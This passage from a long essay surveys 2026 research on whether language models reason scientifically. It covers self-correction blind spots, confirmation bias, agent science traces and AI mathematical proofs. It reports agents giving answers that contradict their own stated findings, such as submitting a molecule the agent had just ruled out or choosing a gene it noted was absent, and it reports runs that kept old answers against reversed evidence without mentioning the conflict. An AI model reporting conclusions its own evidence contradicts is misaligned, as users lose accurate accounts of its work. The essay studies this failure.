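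To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so it is very unlikely that they taught it mathematics it had lacked.

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot on this test, and some recover slightly more often from errors in their own text than from errors in a user's. Qwen3-32B provides the clearest comparison because its extended reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. With reasoning off, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own text. Appending "Wait" raised this to 79%, and switching reasoning on raised it to 89%.

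Every text in the benchmark contains an error, so these scores don't measure how often a model would change a correct answer to a wrong one. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites earlier research in which models did this when they tried to correct themselves. It recommends having a model review its work in a fresh session, where it receives its earlier output as outside text.

### Naming an error and working around it

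Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, examined the effect of the labels around a claim more closely. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's thoughts. In some versions, they then repeated it word for word in a user's message, in the output of a tool, or in a block labelled as memory. Every version ended with the same instruction to audit the reasoning so far. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. These are results for arithmetic:

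| Model | Claim only in the model's thoughts | Claim repeated as "memory" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss 20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% |

Each figure is based on about 30 problems, all chosen because the model had initially failed to correct the error. In a smaller check, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 corrected every error, regardless of where it appeared. Neither study tested recent models, including the newest reasoning models.

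Repeating the claim inside the model's thoughts raised Qwen2.5's rate by only 7 points, so the repetition itself wasn't what helped. A general warning in the prompt that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered Qwen2.5's rate from 17% to 3%.

Models that failed this test often still reached the right answer by recalculating without mentioning the wrong claim. Moving the claim did not significantly change the accuracy of their final answers. Chen and colleagues measured whether a model's output points out a wrong step, while Tsui measured whether the model recovers from it. Pointing out the error matters when a person or another program will reuse the intermediate steps.

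Chen and colleagues also argue that the label matters more than "Wait", because adding that word to the start of the user's message didn't help further. But Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own text, where it directly affects what the model writes next, so both findings can hold. Tsui also measured how a network's intermediate numbers differ when an error is in the user's text rather than the model's, then shifted them towards their values for the user's text. This made two small models correct more of their own errors. Appending "Wait" also increased corrections but hardly moved the numbers in that direction, which is evidence that it works through a separate mechanism.

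A theory published in July 2026 claims to explain the blind spot mathematically. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, treat an error as a disturbance in the model's intermediate numbers. A quantity ρ describes whether the disturbance grows or shrinks as the model continues writing. They argue that the blind spot arises exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" removes it if the word's relative effect κ, which lies between 0 and 1, satisfies

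κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

This condition fails in the cases it is meant for. If ρ is 1, the threshold is 0, and if ρ is 1.5, it is −0.2. Any word with any effect would then remove the blind spot, but Tsui found that some words work better than others. The proof also ends with the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold. And the theory treats a user's error as text but a model's own error as a disturbance, although both were text in Tsui's experiment. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions closely match measured blind spots, but the explanation based on training data has much better support.

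### Looking for evidence against a guess

A model can correct an arithmetic slip just by recalculating, but to give up a hypothesis it may first have to look for evidence against it, which people often fail to do. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, but not that the rule was any three increasing numbers. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. A triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 3, would also get a "yes", which would refute the guess.

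Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first try, and 21 found it eventually. The six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it. The ratio was 0.24 for participants whose first announcement was wrong.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a similar task with a wider range of rules, counting a model twice if it could run with or without extended reasoning. With up to 45 tests per rule, the models each found between 6% and 73% of the rules. All of them mostly proposed triples that fitted their guess, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a ratio of 0.66. The models showed the same bias as people, but we can't tell from the scores which are better at the task, because the models had to state a guess before every test and mostly faced different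 rules.

A test that fits the guess can still be useful, because it can refute the guess. If someone guesses "odd numbers" and the rule is "prime numbers", the triple 9, 15, 21 fits the guess but gets a "no". But the hidden rules in this study were generally broad, and the models that more often tried to refute their guesses found more of the rules. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) reports the same relationship in 1,200 similar games.

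More reasoning did not make the models more critical of their guesses. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Advice that psychologists had developed for people worked better. In one version, the solver must propose a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. In another, the solver looks for two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. With such prompts, the average success rate of the six reasoning models rose from 42% to 56%. The models without extended reasoning gained little from the first version and did slightly worse with the second.

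### AI agents doing science

Scientific work requires all of these habits together. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks from eight fields. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required the agent to find something unknown, such as the structure of a molecule, the metals dissolved in a sample or the layout of an electrical circuit. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b.

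To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers analysed 626 traces, the full records of what an agent wrote and did in a run. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under test, labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments to an answer, and linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it contradicts. A program then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns.

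In 68% of the traces, the agent ignored evidence it had collected. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in 26% it revised a hypothesis after evidence had refuted it. Only 7% contained several independent tests of one hypothesis. The models differed considerably:

| Share of traces in which the agent … | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
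| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from several kinds of measurement, including an NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms there are in each kind of position. The agent suspected an ester with an isopropyl group, which contains two identical CH₃ groups and so six matching hydrogens. It used a tool to simulate this molecule's spectrum, and the simulation had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent correctly concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." But it didn't propose another molecule. It called a tool to work out a chemical formula, and soon afterwards submitted the isopropyl ester as its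 final answer, on the grounds that simulations are approximate and other signals fitted. Approximation can't explain the mismatch, because a simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure.

The headline percentages are harder to interpret than this example. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if the agent left even one result unused, and an agent that collects more results has more chances to do so. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, has the worst figure in that row. The 71% also includes traces in which the agent's first hypothesis was correct, so it had nothing to revise. The study doesn't report the share of refuted hypotheses that agents abandoned, which would be the most informative number.

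The labelling adds some uncertainty too. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they checked in a sample of 25 traces. But the labelling model had instructions to leave out uncertain links, and evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing, so the 68% may be too high. Ríos-García and colleagues write that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the task and that the agents did not, but they didn't label any human scientists' work for comparison.

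### When the data no longer support the answer

An experiment avoids the need to interpret an agent's reasoning if it changes the evidence and checks whether the answer changes as well. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this in October 2026 with 18 multiple-choice questions about which genes are active in which cells. For each question, they prepared one version of the data files without the decisive evidence and another in which it pointed to a different option. These are the results for four of the models:

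| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 98% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Correct without any data | 85% | 89% | 74% | 81% |
| Evidence removed: said the data could not decide | 41% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Evidence reversed: gave the new answer | 59% | 52% | 72% | 65% |

Averaged over the three Claude models, agents answered 95% of the questions correctly. But only 41% of their answers were correct on the original data and also responded to both changes.

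Agents often noticed that something was missing from the data but answered as before. In one run, the agent was asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, after Zhang and Li had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent wrote that PECAM1 was absent and chose it anyway as "the only option left". In 84% of the Claude runs where the agent wrote that the data were not enough to answer the question, it still gave the original answer.

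This is partly because the questions are multiple choice, which forces an agent to pick an answer. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents earned less than half as much credit for the old answer after the evidence was removed as they had without it. Their accuracy on the intact data stayed the same. The extra option didn't help with reversed evidence, where the data do support an answer.

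It can also be reasonable to keep an answer that new data contradict. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of a fact from the published literature, and a new dataset is 20 times more likely if the fact is false. Bayes' rule reduces the odds from 99:1 to about 5:1, so the agent should still believe the fact, though less firmly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) proposes Bayes' rule as a standard for AI agents and measures how far their probabilities depart from it. But an agent that distrusts a dataset for good reason should say so. In Zhang and Li's experiment, most runs that kept the old answer despite reversed evidence never mentioned a conflict.

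In ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, so the agents could no longer rely on what they had learned about the genes in training. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore analyse the data correctly, but what they remembered about the genes had been interfering.

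### Making beliefs explicit

An agent's hypotheses are usually scattered through pages of reasoning, where they are easy to lose track of, so some researchers have agents keep a formal record of them.

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) propose such a record, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with its probability of being true. It can change this probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In one run, the agent tried to explain how atoms arrange themselves in a family of crystals. It gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 after testing. A revised version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, and the agent then turned to a different kind of explanation.

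For comparison, Takahara and Mizoguchi ran an agent that used the same model, GPT-5.5, with an ordinary planning method. It spent 83% of its steps on tests. It spent none on updating beliefs, partly because it had no registry in which to record them. They ran each agent only three times. The comparison covers only how the agents worked, so it doesn't show whether the protocol leads to better conclusions.

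*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did measure conclusions. Its system keeps several rival hypotheses, each written as a causal model, a set of equations specifying which quantities affect which others. It chooses an experiment for which the hypotheses predict different results, and records each prediction before running the experiment. When a prediction fails, the system writes down what was wrong with the hypothesis and makes the smallest change that would fix it, such as a new value for a constant or, if necessary, a new causal link. It then checks the revised hypothesis against all earlier experiments and discards it if it contradicts them. Without this check, an agent could revise a hypothesis to explain the latest result and leave it unable to explain older ones.

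Zhao and colleagues tested the system on problems that involve discovering unfamiliar physical laws by experiment:

| | GPT-5.4, ordinary agent | GPT-5.4 with EvoSCM | GPT-5.5, ordinary agent | GPT-5.5 with EvoSCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for explanations | 40% | 65% | 52% | 75% |
| Solved on the first attempt | 2% | 38% | 7% | 56% |
| Solved within five attempts | 9% | 55% | 27% | 64% |
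| Experimental episodes used | 1,045 | 736 | 2,206 | 1,685 |

All the scores for five attempts are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests there were only 11 problems. EvoSCM also changes several things at once, including how the agent chooses experiments, so better belief revision may account for only part of the gain. Other add-ons, including one that stores lessons from earlier attempts, helped far less or made results worse.

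These gains are evidence against Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusion that improving the program around a model cannot alone repair the model's reasoning. In their statistical analysis, the program accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But they compared two simple programs, neither designed to keep track of hypotheses.

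### Habit or inability?

Adding a single word can make a model reject its own statements, and so can switching on reasoning while the weights stay the same. Neither would work if models simply lacked the ability. For planted errors, the evidence therefore clearly favours the explanation that models fail to correct them out of a habit that comes from training.

Training can also replace the habit with a better one. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded the tests that Qwen3-8B proposed when a prompt told it to think in opposites, then fine-tuned the model to propose such tests without the prompt. Afterwards, it found more hidden rules and did better on a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine. It also improved at competition mathematics. The researchers told each model when an answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times. On the 2025 AIME problems, the original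 model eventually solved 33% and the fine-tuned one 60%. The same training brought the larger Qwen3-32B only small gains in mathematics, which could have been due to chance.

The evidence from scientific work is less clear. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run to continue from. On tasks with a known procedure, one or two steps raised the success rate. On tasks that required testing hypotheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. If bad habits early in a run were the only problem, a good start should have helped more, so these models probably also lacked some of the necessary skill. This is still not a limit of the architecture, since all three models are language models and one revised refuted hypotheses in three times as many traces as another.

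Strong prior beliefs seem to be the hardest to change. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's experiments, evidence overturned the agent's initial judgments in both directions, but every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have been confident only when it had good reason to be. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that it may also have failed to test its favourite hypotheses severely enough.

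## Does choosing words by probability rule out discoveries?

A model can test a new hypothesis only if it first writes one. Critics doubt that it will, because training favours what people have already written.

### Why training might work against new ideas

This argument is strongest when put as a small calculation. Suppose 1,000 training texts answer the same scientific question. Of these, 990 give the accepted theory and 10 give a rival, and both theories are wrong. The model's average error on these answers is lowest if it gives the accepted theory a probability of 99%, the rival 1% and the correct theory 0%. If it gives the correct theory 1% anyway and shrinks the other two in proportion, its average error rises by 0.01 (−log 0.99), and training pushes that 1% back down. More data of the same kind would only bring the model closer to the frequencies in the texts.

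Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a different objection in a June 2026 speech. According to The Decoder, Sutton described discovery as a process of producing different options, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He accepts that language models produce variety but thinks they mostly lack evaluation. In his account, a new idea that "flickers into existence" is lost if nothing recognises its value.

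Sutton's objection would hold even if good ideas were fairly common in a model's output, but it applies only when nothing tests that output. Sutton lists search and reinforcement learning among the processes that evaluate what they generate, and developers now use both with language models.

### Likely after which prompt?

The calculation with 1,000 texts assumes that many people have answered the question. For a new problem there are no frequencies to match, so the model's probabilities depend on what its weights have learned from other texts. The number 308,347,715 hardly ever appears on the web, but after "48,217 × 6,395 =" it is the most likely continuation for a model that has learned to multiply. Similarly, a step in a proof can be rare in text overall but likely once the problem and the earlier steps are in the context.

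This reply works only if the training text is mostly right. A model that predicts web text perfectly should also predict people's mistakes. Before 2026, every announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, had failed, so such a model, if asked for a proof, would have written another failed one. Reinforcement learning changes the training target by rewarding correct answers instead of typical ones.

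### Sampling and checking

An answer that is unlikely on any one attempt can still turn up over many attempts. Suppose a proof requires 20 choices, and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). If a checker can test each choice separately, the model can keep the correct ones and retry only the others. Each choice takes two tries on average, so the proof takes about 40 tries. Most of the reduction comes from keeping the correct choices, which Sutton calls selective retention.

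The checker has to be very reliable. If one candidate in a million is right and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, about 10,000 wrong answers get through along with the right one. In mathematics, the program Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, but a proposed drug or material has to be tested in a laboratory. In *Math 2.0*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) says AI has advanced so quickly in his field partly because proofs can be verified objectively and require no data from the physical world, and because an enormous mathematical literature is available in digital form.

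### Facts that appear only once

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) derived limits on how often a model that imitates its training data well should state something both new and true. They based these limits on the facts that occur exactly once in the training data, which they call monofacts. Their theory assumes that each document states one fact. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents. If 100,000 out of a million documents each state a fact found in no other, the rate is 0.10.

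If someone removes one document at random, the chance that its fact appears in none of the others is exactly the monofact rate. A new document from the same source should therefore state an unseen fact about 10% of the time. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the estimate in 2024 to explain hallucinations in calibrated models. A model is calibrated if, within each group of statements it treats as equally likely, its probability matches the average probability of those statements in the source. In this example, such a model gives unseen statements a total probability of about 10%. Kalai and Vempala also assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, almost everything new the model says would then be false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that no learning method could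 make discoveries under this assumption.

They replaced it with a division of the unseen statements into two groups. One is a frontier of plausible statements, and the other is a vast remainder that is almost entirely false. Given the training data, each statement on the frontier has a probability of being true that lies between two numbers, α and β. This fixes an exchange rate between discoveries and false statements from the frontier:

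α / (1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected false statements ≤ β / (1 − β)

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.5, the model makes at least one discovery for every four false statements and at most one discovery for each false statement. A higher β allows more discoveries per false statement, but the discoveries are then ones the data already made likely.

The theory also limits how much probability the model can give to discoveries in total:

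expected probability of a discovery ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling term)

The true probability of all unseen facts is about equal to the monofact rate. The model's probability for the frontier can exceed this by at most the calibration error, a number between 0 and 1. At most a share β of the model's outputs from the frontier are true. With a monofact rate of 0.10, a calibration error of 0.02 and a β of 0.5, the probability that the model outputs a true statement from the frontier is at most 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.02) = 0.06, ignoring the sampling term. That term accounts for chance in which documents ended up in the data, and would raise the limit by less than 0.002 with a million documents and 95% confidence.

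There is also a lower limit, which depends on how much of the model's new output misses the frontier. If half of it does and α is 0.2, the lower limit is 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.008, again ignoring small terms. So between 0.8% and 6% of this model's statements should be discoveries.

Even the lower figure would be a remarkable rate for a system that can write millions of statements, provided something could pick out the true ones. The theory therefore supports part of the critics' argument. Close imitation limits how often a model says something new and true, but it doesn't make discoveries impossible. The theory also describes statements that a model makes without a prompt. Training that moves the model away from its source, such as reinforcement learning, can increase the calibration error and so loosen the upper limit.

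The theory suits empirical facts better than mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues exclude a statement from the frontier if the training data already determine that it is true. A theorem follows from axioms that are in any large collection of text, so on a strict reading no theorem would count as a discovery. They also acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, which makes the limits difficult to calculate for a real model.

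### New materials and DNA edits

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data with different monofact rates. In one task, the model had to name the exact formula of a material, given its chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of its crystal structure that did not reveal the composition. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database. The test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy, which postdates both models' knowledge cutoffs.

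For this task, a monofact was a set of elements that occurred in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so if both were in the data, neither would count as a monofact. The other task was to find a single edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce given levels of activity in three cell types. For that task, a sequence was a monofact if it shared at most 150 letters with any other training example.

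The researchers raised the monofact rate from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the number of examples the same. As the rate rose, both models recovered a larger share of targets exactly in both tasks, whether they had one attempt or 16. When gpt-oss-20b had to name unseen materials from the same period as its training data, it gave more false answers as well as more correct ones, as the exchange rate predicts. Longer reasoning improved the scores but didn't change the trend.

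Training sets with more monofacts usually have more variety, which could have explained the result. To rule this out, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered the same 5,000 sets of elements. At a monofact rate of zero, each set occurred twice. At 40%, 4,000 sets occurred once and the other 1,000 occurred six times each. The models still recovered more new materials at the higher rate. The trend disappeared when the models went through the same examples three or five times. In those runs, the calibration error grew with the monofact rate, which should weaken the effect according to the theory.

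However, the experiment is fairly loosely connected to the theorem. The Good–Turing estimate applies to a random sample, but the researchers selected examples to reach a chosen rate. The prompts also helped the models a great deal, because each one described a material that people had already found. On the other hand, the scoring was strict, because a different material with the same properties would have counted as a failure even if it was new and useful.

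### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a more direct test, because nobody knew the answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Four days after publication, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

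The model found these proofs with too little computation to have tried millions of unlikely texts. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from a single agent with a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. If a 60-page paper takes about 60,000 tokens, even 20 million would cover only about 330 complete drafts. Adding ten failed problems for every success, each with the same amount of computation, raises the total to a few thousand. So the model must have given the right ideas a substantial probability once the problem and its own partial work were in the context.

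One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing information that lets a few random checks reveal errors. The new code differs from both the "long code" and the "short code" that specialists already knew. Moshkovitz also found the paper horribly written, and she still thinks there may be a proof using a more natural code.

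Her description is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model writes whatever its field would most likely have written. People were also making progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

The most popular answer for the exponent of matrix multiplication was wrong. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and others later reached about 2.37. OpenAI's October release included a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which Aaronson says uses a completely different approach from the earlier ones. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes 10^12 steps, an exponent of 2.373 gives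 about 3 × 10^9, and 9/4 gives 10^9.

On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that the true value was 2. A model that repeated the majority opinion would also have given 2 as the answer. The October results also settled a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected.

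The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It states that all the zeros whose position was in doubt have a real part of exactly 1/2. In October, OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of the whole hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports the result. The title is deliberately ironic, since "stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021.

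A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another central conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. It concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables take relatively few additions and multiplications to compute, but if the conjecture is true, permanents don't. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows at least as fast as exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The different bounds suggest that the two proofs didn't use exactly the same argument.

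### New ideas or new combinations?

Combining known methods can evidently work where no expert expected it to, though critics could reply that the models did nothing more than combine them. The October result on the zeta function gives these critics some support. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and they quote a commenter who rated its originality as "nothing much". But the paper also proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after certain multiples are removed. The number theorist Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without proving the Riemann hypothesis itself. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that the proof stunned leading mathematicians.

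Another proof avoided the step where mathematicians had been stuck. In 1970, mathematicians showed that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions remained open because nobody could find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof uses no such formula and relies on two other new results from the same release.

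In an October 9 update to *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson wrote of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers", only two days after writing that apparently almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet. Moshkovitz's remark carries more weight because it concerns a specific construction in her own field, although she also wrote early, on the day of the release.

The argument from probability fails whichever description is right. Even a proof that settles an open conjecture by combining old methods is a text nobody had written before, and if the argument were right, a model would hardly ever produce one. The results don't show whether a model could come up with the new concepts that a theory like relativity requires. They also don't show that models can solve most problems. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine out of ten of the problems it attempted, and Tao notes that most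 problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive computation. He adds that AI still performs poorly on tasks that are subjective, require interaction with the real world or have little data.

### Hypotheses without a proof checker

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so somebody has to judge which ideas deserve an experiment. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge ideas about problems from their own work. The team extracted the puzzle and background from 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. They then had 26 language models propose hypotheses and sent each author five to rate. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

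The 19 models without extended reasoning tended to propose similar ideas, as you would expect from the argument from probability. The seven reasoning models' ideas were about as varied as those of the human authors. Both kinds of model choose their words by probability, so that can't be why the models without extended reasoning had such similar ideas.

All the models had trouble with null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues use the term for a prediction that an expected effect doesn't exist, for example that a drug has no influence on a symptom it is supposed to relieve. Researchers had proposed one in only 0.8% of the papers, but every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Such predictions can be important. Bao and colleagues cite the 1887 experiment in which Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion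 through the ether, the medium that was thought to carry light, and failed to find it.

The most likely cause is the training text, since scientists rarely publish findings of no effect. Training models to please people could also make them less likely to propose such ideas, but base models did not consistently do better. This is good evidence for a weaker form of the critics' argument, because a kind of idea that is rare in the data became even rarer in the output. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the authors may have had early results that were not available to any model.

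The models' reluctance also seems to depend on the question. In mathematics, 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, so the model often concluded that a conjecture was false. A conjecture already raises the question of whether it is true, whereas in the survey the models had to think of the possibility of no effect themselves.

Bao and colleagues also tested the evaluation step that Sutton considers missing. They had three models, all from 2025, rate hypotheses on the same 1 to 9 scale that the scientists used. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models gave almost everything upper-middle scores, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Two of the models also rated the authors' own hypotheses as less novel than AI-generated ones. DeepSeek-R1 gave the authors' hypotheses an average of 6.2 and the AI-generated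 ones 7.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 4.4 and 6.7.

Bao and colleagues improved these judgements by further training a model with 14 billion weights on the scientists' ratings. Given two biology hypotheses, the model agreed with the scientist 69% of the time about which was more novel. For comparison, independent reviewers of the same conference papers agree about 61% of the time on which of two papers is better, though that is a different task.

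The scientists also preferred likely ideas. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as much on how probable they thought it was as on how novel they thought it was. They knew that the ideas came from AI, which may have affected their answers, and senior researchers were less willing to pursue the ideas regardless of how they rated them. Scientists may therefore leave a language model's surprising hypothesis untested because they prefer a more likely one.

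## Could a model replace the concepts it was trained on?

A proof or hypothesis can be new and still use only existing concepts. Relativity required physicists to change what they meant by time, space and gravity, so critics often cite it as something a language model could never do.

### Misra's argument from Bayesian inference

Misra accepts that a model trained on pre-1915 physics could refine Newtonian calculations and connect existing results in creative ways. But he says it could not reject absolute time, the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone, and propose spacetime instead.

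The date is too late for the example. Einstein gave up absolute time in his 1905 theory of special relativity, and Hermann Minkowski introduced spacetime in 1908. Physics texts from before 1915 describe both. They lack only the finished general theory of relativity, which dates from November 1915 and explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime. A test of the step Misra describes would need training text that ends before 1905.

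Misra links his conclusion to measurements of how closely transformers approximate Bayesian inference, which applies Bayes' rule to a list of hypotheses. Suppose a coin comes up heads either 50% or 90% of the time, and both hypotheses start out equally likely. After five heads in a row, the 90% hypothesis has a probability of about 95%. But if the coin has two heads, no number of tosses will reveal this, because that hypothesis isn't on the list.

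Misra reports that in controlled settings, the entropy, or uncertainty, of the transformers' predictions was within 0.1 bits of the correct value, and their attention matched the true probabilities of the hypotheses. For comparison, a 50:50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 68:32 choice has about 0.9. Misra says the measurements also reveal the boundary between sophisticated interpolation and genuine discovery.

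These experiments don't establish such a boundary. Researchers can compute the true probabilities only if they know the full list of hypotheses, so these experiments use a closed list by design. They measure how well a network weighs the hypotheses on that list, but can't show which hypotheses a model trained on a whole literature can represent.

Bayesian inference also doesn't need a short list of hypotheses. The ideal predictor that Mészáros and colleagues describe gives some probability to every program that fits the data, including any that computes the predictions of relativity. A system can therefore be perfectly Bayesian and still arrive at a theory that nobody has written down. Misra may be right about real models, but his measurements don't show that he is, because they would be the same if he were wrong.

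### Einstein's jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, reaches a similar conclusion by a more detailed argument. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine:

```
E: sense experience --jump--> A: axioms --deduction--> S: statements
        ^                                                  |
        +--------------------- testing --------------------+
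```

Zahavy then asks which kind of inference could get from E to A, using a classification by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce's own example was a bag of beans:

| Inference | What is known | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag. They are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
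| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction is a guess at an explanation, which can be a particular fact, as with the beans, or a new rule.

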